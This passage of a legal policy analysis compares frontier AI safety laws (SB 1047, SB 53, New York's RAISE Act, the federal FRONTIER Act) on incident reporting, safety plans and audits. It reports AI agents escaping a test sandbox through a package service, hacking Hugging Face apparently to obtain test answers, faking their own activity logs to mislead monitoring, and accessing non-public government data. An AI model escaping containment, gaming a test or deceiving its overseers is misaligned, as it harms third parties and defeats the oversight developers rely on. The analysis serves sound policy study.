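| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Yes | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
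| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both direct the report to law enforcement, though California also allows another suitable authority. New York gives developers 72 hours in ordinary cases. The federal reporting period would start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which is earlier than in California, where it starts when the incident is discovered.

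In California, if thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer has no duty to report the theft until someone is injured. This is odd because nobody can reverse the theft, and the July draft did not make reporting depend on an injury.

Deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. This is probably because developers learn what their models do mostly from logs, monitoring software and tests. A model that falsifies these makes everything else the company reports less reliable, and a warning that comes only after an injury has little value.

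The exception for tests protects research. A laboratory that studies deception sets up situations in which a model gains by lying, so a successful experiment produces a lie. If companies had to report each lie, the state would receive many reports about deliberate experiments, and companies would have a reason to run fewer of them.

The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so some cases are hard to classify. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a route to the wider internet that the researcher had not requested. If it had hidden that extra step from its monitors, the exception would probably not apply, because the test was designed to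 elicit an escape, not concealment.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran drafted a wider exception for their AI Kill Switch Act, which generally excludes incidents during red teaming or other structured testing, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The sponsors later cited the breach in support of the bill, although it might not cover the incident.

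### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it stored the answers to their test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July were recovered, and that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

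SB 53 was the only one of these texts in force at the time. Its elements apply as follows.

OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both count as frontier models if OpenAI trained them with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they were released. It very likely used that much compute, given its size, but outsiders can't confirm it.

OpenAI lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, since they left an environment it had built to hold them and did things nobody had asked for. SB 53 does not define "loss of control," but its category for such incidents requires death or bodily injury, and no one has reported any.

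**Catastrophic harm.** The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was the kind of conduct this category covers, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it did not cause enough damage to qualify. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. Even if a court treated both break-ins as a single incident, nothing suggests losses near the $1 billion threshold.

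Deception is the only category with a real argument for reporting. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that it applied, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Mission Local reports that in late August METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log misleads the developer's monitoring, so the evidence of deception is now much stronger.

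KQED reads the exception for tests as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, under which the exception doesn't apply because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

That leaves the condition that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to meet, since an event with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI's account supports the opposite view. The company wrote that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That is close to the unsupervised conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Still, a company could reply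 that faking logs to cheat on a test shows little about the risk of a $1 billion disaster. OpenAI arguably had a duty to report, but it also had a respectable defence.

The other texts give clearer answers:

| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm |
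| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Almost certainly | Loss of control that damaged another company's property, with no minimum amount |
| SB 53 as enacted | Doubtful | Whether the deception demonstrated increased catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Loss of control, with no harm needed |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, but SB 53 as it stood a year before the attack would have covered it too. The edits to SB 53 between July and September 2025 did more to remove the clear duty than Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

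More broadly, Arnold and Llerena criticize the deception category for requiring a developer to establish facts that the report is supposed to bring out. They want laws to require developers to report unexpected events, signs of dangerous ability and security failures before any harm occurs, and to let an agency adjust the list. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by dropping the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control.

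### What California learned, and when

OpenAI announced its models' role in the hack on 21 July. If it had a duty under SB 53 and discovered the incident that day, its report was due by 5 August. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to exclude an ordinary data theft, but a weaker one for excluding an attack that a company's own models carried out.

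It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Developers submit reports through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and SB 53 (in AGORA's copy) exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The first public summary, with anonymised totals, is due from 1 January 2027. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which.

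The state learned much more from an investigation that did not depend on SB 53's reporting duty. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made 27 such incidents public. Not all of the more than 80 incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

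Bonta's two claims rest on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim requires 50 casualties. His office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", which could also matter under SB 53, because that law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks. If a court agrees, developers will find it harder to leave escapes from testing out of their safety plans. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

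The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. The exception for tests would not apply, because a training run is not an evaluation. Even so, SB 53 would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its monitors in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk.

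### The Medicare portal

The Medicare portal access revealed in September 2026 is harder to test because less is known about it. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, but IBTimes UK does not name the sites. Australia and the United States both have a public health insurance programme called Medicare, so it is unclear whether the portal was one of those sites.

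The website's location has little effect on the legal result. If the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, it was a frontier model regardless. It is less clear than in the Hugging Face case whether there was a loss of control, because an agent with permission to browse the web might reach a portal without escaping from anything. It would then have exceeded its instructions, and SB 53 does not settle whether that counts as loss of control.

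The harm requirement is the main obstacle. Reading records injures nobody directly, and copying them may not be "damage to, or loss of, property", because the agency still has its data. Even if a court accepted a loss of $200 for each person whose record the agent read, the total would exceed $1 billion only if the agent had read the records of more than five million people. On the known facts, SB 53 required no report unless the agent had deceived OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would require a report if the access counts as loss of control.

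### Containment language for the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes the request to the summer's escapes. In Congress, proposals went beyond reporting. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he would try to get "explicit containment prescription guidelines" into the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He thought the bill already assumed containment, since it relies on outside organisations to assess how the largest developers manage risk. He offered no statutory wording and asked for ideas on how to codify the guidelines.

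It would be difficult to word a rule that prevents AI agents from escaping a test sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox was isolated except for one service, and the agents escaped through it. OpenAI's setup in July might already have satisfied a rule that required developers to test dangerous models without direct internet access. To prevent the escape, a rule would also have had to cover the software that connects a sandbox to everything else, or require someone to watch the agents closely enough to stop them.

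## The duties, from preventing harm to publishing a safety plan

A rule that an agent must never leave its sandbox would hold a developer to a result. The first version of SB 1047 contained duties close to that. Later Californian texts moved away from them, and SB 53 mainly requires large developers to describe their own precautions and act on the description. The texts since 2024 combine four duties:

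1. The developer satisfies itself, before training starts, that the model will be safe.
2. The developer takes reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.
3. The developer publishes a safety plan and follows it.
4. Someone outside the company checks its work.

Suppose a company's safety plan does not mention biology, so its staff never test whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen. The company breaks the duty to satisfy itself that the model is safe, since it cannot rule out a danger it has not looked for. It probably breaks the duty of care too, because other laboratories run such tests. But it does not break a duty to publish a plan and follow it, because it did everything in its plan. An outside auditor would catch the gap only if the law let the auditor judge the plan itself.

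### Judging a model before it exists

The first version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (SB 1047, 2024) required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that certified this conclusion under penalty of perjury was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

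Under the bill, a developer could make the determination if it expected its model to score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than a model that already had one or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous abilities. This shortcut helped companies behind the frontier, but a company at the frontier had to rule out dangers in a model more capable than any it had tested, before training it.

By April legislators had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", as the State of California's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train the model without already knowing this. The Chamber concluded that this "perpetual catch-22" prevented developers from training frontier models at all, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy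 and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

Developers could train a model without the exemption, contrary to the Chamber's claim, though the Chamber was right that they could hardly use the exemption before training. They first had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The February text also required them to follow official guidance and barred them from starting if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, they could test the model and seek the exemption again.

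The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024. It accepted the Chamber's point about timing, but also thought it made little sense to exempt some models entirely when the bill assumed that all models of that size were risky. As a result of the Chamber's complaint, every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess risks. In return, the state dropped the idea that a developer could certify an untrained model as harmless.

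### Shutdown and the state division

The February bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's "custody, control, or possession". Open-source developers feared they would have to build a kill switch into models that other people downloaded. In June the committee limited the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer itself controlled, and explained that the switch could be in the hardware that runs the model. A developer that published a model's weights could therefore comply without being able to stop other people's copies. Nobody knows how to recall published weights, so the change sacrificed little protection in practice.

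The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certificates, written safety guidance, accredited auditors, charged fees and advised on AI-related states of emergency. The February version required developers to "implement" the division's guidance, but by July they only had to "consider" it. The June amendments put the division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and gave it power over the compute thresholds.

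Some changes that month strengthened the bill. The February text required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee worried that a court might read this as only a duty to try, so it replaced the word with a prohibition. It also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, whereas the earlier bill had only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors.

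### The August amendments

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested. Its main objection was to penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that a new state agency with no experience of building such models might be wrong about which precautions work.

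On 15 August Wiener published amendments that granted much of this. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, allows a comparison with Anthropic's letter:

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but an existing agency took over thresholds, guidance and rules for auditors |
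| Before harm, enforce only against missing or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges the developer's care | Added |
| Drop criminal penalties for false certificates | Done |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Done |
| Stop requiring a full list of tests before training | Developers record the tests before release |
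| Treat a fine-tune as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum added |
| Drop the checks that cloud providers must make on customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept |

Others besides Anthropic wanted these changes. Calvin attributes the removal of the division to people who worried about excessive overhead, and the removal of the pricing rule to start-ups and larger companies. Wiener acknowledged that the amendments did not give every group everything it had asked for, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

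The amendments limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a company that published no plan or lied about its plan. Under the amended bill, a company that did either without causing harm or imminent danger faced no civil penalty, though the attorney general could still seek a court order.

Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The old standard required evidence that justified confidence in the model, while the new one required a developer to do what a reasonable developer would do. The difference matters most when nobody has a reliable test for a dangerous ability. A developer who has run every available test may still lack grounds for confidence, so the old standard could block the release, while the new one would probably allow it. Ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care,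 so the amended bill mostly spelled out an existing duty for AI developers.

Anthropic thought that relying on liability should appeal even to people who doubted catastrophic risk, because they could decline to guard against it "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A company that considers a disaster impossible does not expect to pay for one, so liability deters it least, even though it most needs a rule.

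The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances. Anthropic still objected to the power to set binding requirements for private auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener's office reported that the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Newsom vetoed it in September. His main objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

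### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had lobbied against SB 1047. Even so, the group's draft followed the vetoed bill's principles surprisingly closely, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

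The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, started from the fact that AI companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do. It compared them with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It argued that if the law made AI companies disclose their risk assessments and safeguards, officials and outside experts could base later policy on better evidence. The report also recommended mandatory incident reporting by developers, voluntary reporting by users, independent assessment, and whistleblower protection that covers more than reports of lawbreaking.

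The tobacco comparison only partly supports disclosure. Tobacco companies had done the research and hidden it, so disclosure would have revealed the danger. An AI developer may not know what its model can do, and it can disclose only what it has tested for. Independent assessment would help, because an outsider may run tests that the developer did not think of or preferred to avoid.

Until early July, Wiener's SB 53 was largely a whistleblower bill. He then added a duty to publish safety protocols and release reports, and stressed on social media that the new version imposed "No liability". A year earlier, Anthropic had proposed that companies write and publish their own safety plans, that the state enforce honesty about them, and that a company whose weak plan contributed to a catastrophe share the liability. SB 53 adopted the first two parts but not the liability, which in Anthropic's proposal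 was the reason the state could leave the plans' content to the companies. Ordinary negligence law still applies, because SB 53 does not relieve a developer of duties under other laws.

### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. In the text archived by AGORA, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

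Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside involvement. A system card, which many laboratories already publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

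Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" they make of internal-use risks. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it approaches those risks.

The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. These rules don't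 cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role. The state's general whistleblower law protects that engineer when reporting illegal conduct, but may not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident or publish a transparency report faces no penalty under it. The attorney general might still sue a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that other laws forbid.

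Under SB 1047, a first violation carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and a repeat violation up to 30%. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

### The cuts of summer 2025

SB 53 was stronger in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published analyses in July and September that show what Wiener gave up in between:

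| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030, on compliance with the company's own plan | None |
| Safety plan | Described "in specific detail" | How the company "approaches" each subject |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Company publishes its reasons | No such duty |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
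| Ability to shut a model down | Company discloses whether it has it | Not mentioned |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety responsibilities |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee listed most of these changes as answers to opponents' concerns. Removing contractors' protection affects the people the law might rely on most, because companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for failures. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Their requests included at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty, which they did not get. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

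The July audits would have begun in 2030 to give auditing firms time to develop. They would have tested compliance with the company's own protocol, so they would have caught a company that claimed to run tests and did not, but not the plan that never mentions biology. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill put into effect the working group's principle of "trust but verify", but the enacted law relies much more on trust than on verification. Without the audits, the state depends on whistleblowers and on what developers write about themselves.

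### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment removed the prohibition and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final Act mostly follows California's SB 53, and neither state requires an audit. New York's Act does require faster incident reports, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise large developers. That office could ask questions about a weak plan, which California's law leaves to the attorney general.

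Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Large developers there must have an outside audit every year starting in 2028, two years earlier than California's July draft would have required.

| Text | Judge safety before training | Care, or a ban on unreasonable risk | Publish a plan and follow it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Yes, or take listed precautions | Ban on training or release | Plan sent to the state, not published | Optional |
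| SB 1047 as vetoed | Listed precautions only | Yes | Yes | Compulsory |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yearly from 2028 |

California returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which leave audits voluntary. AB 1405 grew out of a proposal for a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 began as a plan to license private bodies, now called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's controls are adequate. Unlike an auditor who checks only compliance, one who judges adequacy can object to a plan that leaves out biological risks.

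An audit under one of the two laws can reduce a company's liability, which gives developers a reason to volunteer for one. This also revives part of the 2024 idea that a good safety plan should count in court. But a developer chooses and pays the auditor that protects it from lawsuits, so it has an interest in choosing a lenient one. The value of the scheme depends on how strictly the state supervises the auditors. The first Illinois audits may come before California has a working register of auditors, unless the governor's accelerated timetable prevents this.

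### SB 53's first year

Most of the companies the law was written for already had safety plans. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic listed itself, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Meta and xAI had also published frameworks before the law took effect. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents lets a company make public commitments that go beyond its legal ones, since the penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one it adopts under the statute. A false claim about the voluntary policy could still break the rule against misleading statements on catastrophic risk.

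In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protections at that level against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer. OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied with the law.

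A court would have to settle what the framework meant. OpenAI wrote it, so a judge might interpret ambiguous wording against the company, as courts often do with contracts. But SB 53 excuses a developer's statement about compliance if it was made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and OpenAI has the best evidence of what it intended. The dispute shows that vague wording protects a developer even when outsiders read the plan closely.

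Because incident reports are confidential, nobody outside government knows how many the state has received. By early December 2026, no action for a penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, even after the Hugging Face intrusion. The lack of known actions is weak evidence that developers complied, because the state has few ways to discover a breach that a developer does not disclose.

### A weak plan that the company follows

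Suppose a large developer's framework tests for biological risk with 100 multiple-choice questions and treats a model as dangerous only if it answers more than 95 correctly. The framework uses no outside assessors, and its safeguard is a list of blocked words. If a new model answers 90 correctly and the company releases it, the company has followed its framework exactly.

SB 53 probably allows this. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. "We use no outside assessors" arguably describes how the company approaches outside assessment. The attorney general could argue that a test this crude does not identify catastrophic capabilities, so the document is not a compliant framework. But the law sets no minimum against which a judge could measure it.

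Under the February 2024 version of SB 1047, the company could hardly have claimed that this evidence ruled out a hazardous capability, and it would have needed a stronger protocol before training. Under the vetoed version, it would probably have failed to take reasonable care, but it would have faced penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. In Europe, the same test would be hard to defend because companies must evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. In Illinois, an auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its plan would approve the test.

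A publication duty can also reward weak plans. A company that promises outside testing before every release and skips it once risks a $1 million penalty, while a company that promised nothing risks none. The more careful company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less. But publication also discourages weak plans, because customers, employees and legislators can compare them, and after a disaster the victims' lawyers could use another company's stronger plan to show what the company at fault should have done. This pressure is strongest on companies that worry about their reputation or about being sued.

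### A plan rewritten before a release

Suppose a developer's framework bars the release of any model above a risk threshold until specific safeguards are in place. On 1 March, tests show that a new model is above the threshold, and the safeguards are not ready. On 5 March the company raises the threshold, and on 8 March it releases the model. Under SB 53, the company has until 4 April, 27 days after the release, to publish the revised framework and its justification.

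The company would argue that it complied with its framework as amended. The 30-day period supports this, since it implies that a change can take effect before the public sees it. But if the old framework was still on the website on 8 March, the attorney general could reasonably answer that the company was telling the public it followed rules it had abandoned, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance. The transparency report due on the day of release must also summarise the steps the company took under its framework, and the company could hardly do this honestly without revealing the change.

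A well-advised company would avoid this argument by publishing the new framework on or before 8 March. It would then comply fully, because the law sets no standard for the justification. A statement such as "Our competitors have released similar models" would be enough. OpenAI included a similar reason in its April 2025 framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

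In May 2025, before SB 53 took its final form, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard that it applied to Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Such a change may be a sensible clarification or a retreat under pressure, and a reader cannot tell which from the new text alone. A law could make the difference easier to see by requiring the company to follow the framework in force when it tested the model, or by preventing a weaker version from taking effect until some weeks after publication. SB 53 does neither. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a court could have weighed the weakened plan against the company if the model later caused a disaster.

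## Objections that the laws are premature, misdirected or too weak

Most opponents of SB 1047 in 2024 thought the bill was premature, too demanding and aimed at the wrong companies. Other critics think disclosure laws such as SB 53 require too little, because a developer can follow its own weak plan and still release a dangerous model. The two groups disagree partly about how soon such a model will arrive, but several opponents of SB 1047 gave no view on that.

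### Hypothetical harms and missing tests

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the fullest case for waiting in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). SB 1047 would have made developers liable for failing to guard against disasters such as mass casualties. Lofgren argued that developers could not know whether a model could cause such a disaster without standardised tests, which did not yet exist. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She asked the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

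Her point about tests is the stronger one, since a company can't be sure it complies if nobody knows what a safe result looks like. In other new fields, courts deal with this by asking what careful firms were doing at the time. Under amendments that Wiener published eight days after the letter, courts would do the same here. Under the final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a court could consider whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models.

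The point about evidence is weaker. Lofgren cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who had found too little research to measure how much risk open models add. That finding leaves the size of the risk unknown and does not show that it is small. She also wrote that the bill required firms to adhere to National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance that did not yet exist. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance, and NIST had published a draft in July.

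The best-known opponents differed widely in what they expected of future models:

| Opponent | Date | Expectation about dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | May 2024 | Far off; nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | 6 August 2024 | None stated |
| Lofgren | 7 August 2024 | No date; assumed there was time for further study |
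| OpenAI | 21 August 2024 | No date; expected rapid progress and treated weapons risks as a federal matter |
| Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI | Late August 2024 | No date; called AI "nascent" and the harms "hypothetical" |

Of these critics, only LeCun said he expected slow progress. Li's and OpenAI's objections concern burdens on developers and the choice between state and federal rules, so they would be just as strong if dangerous models were due within a year. Lofgren and Ng wanted research first and rules later, which works only if the research finishes before the harm begins, and neither gave a reason to expect that it would.

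In his reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. He cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, gave a more balanced account in January 2025. It stated that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly. A later California Assembly analysis quotes this passage.

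Supporters relied mostly on expert judgement, and some overstated it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered a second letter from House Democrats with *Setting the Record Straight*, claiming that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. Two months later Anthropic, which supported regulation and had tested its own models for this, still described the extra help as small.

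Later evidence favours Lofgren on biology, where the Active Site trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit. It favours Wiener on loss of control, because the Hugging Face intrusion was a real unsupervised cyberattack, though a small one.

Lofgren was also right that the tests were immature, and in 2025 they still could not rule out danger. She had treated this uncertainty as a reason to delay the law, but Anthropic and OpenAI took it as a reason for caution.

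### Newsom's trajectory analysis

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) acknowledged that there was a problem and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a law that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which most naturally means collecting test results over time, fitting a trend and estimating when models will become dangerous.

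The SWE-bench programming scores that Anthropic cited in October 2024 show how hard it is to forecast AI capabilities. The best score rose from 1.96% to 49% in a year, which multiplied the odds of success (solved problems divided by unsolved ones) by 48, from about 0.02 to 0.96. Another rise by the same factor would have brought the odds to about 46, or a score of 98%, by October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, scored 77%.

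The forecast correctly predicted the direction of change but not the level. Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and these came from different versions of the test. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown what score makes a model dangerous to the public.

Newsom gave the job to the working group that Li co-led. Senator Scott Wiener's office quotes its task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The group's June 2025 report mostly drew policy principles from other industries, such as tobacco, and did not estimate when models would become dangerous. It noted that evidence of weapons risks had grown since its draft three months earlier. Newsom therefore signed SB 53 without a trajectory analysis in the ordinary sense, although the law requires large developers to publish some of the results such an analysis would need.

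### Regulating models or uses

Ng argued in TIME that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology when it should have regulated applications. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Making the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would require something impossible, he argued, because the manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build one. He favored measures such as a Senate bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on fake reviews.

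In both examples, the law can find and punish people afterwards. Using a pathogen to kill people is already a crime, so a new rule on that use would add little, and it would not deter an attacker who expects to die. Governments therefore control some general-purpose products before anyone misuses them. The EU, for example, restricts public sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in explosives. Ng could reply that chemists know which concentrations explode, but nobody knows how many training operations make a model dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the compute threshold, but it does not show that rules on uses would work better.

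Rules on uses suit harms such as discriminatory hiring software, but they do much less in two other cases:

- If a criminal gets a chatbot to help plan an attack, the use is already illegal. Only the developer can make the chatbot refuse.
- If a developer's agents escape from a test and attack another company, there is no customer or application to regulate.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a case of the second kind, and it is the best evidence so far against relying only on rules about uses.

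Opponents also complained that the bill ignored present harms. Li wrote that it did not address bias and deepfakes, and Lofgren made a similar point. Wiener answered that California considers such problems in separate bills. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending, several of them about deepfakes. Newsom wrote in the veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. But AB 2930, the bill on Wiener's list that dealt with discrimination by automated decision tools, did not pass that year, so the criticism was fair about discrimination, though not about deepfakes.

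### The veto message and small models

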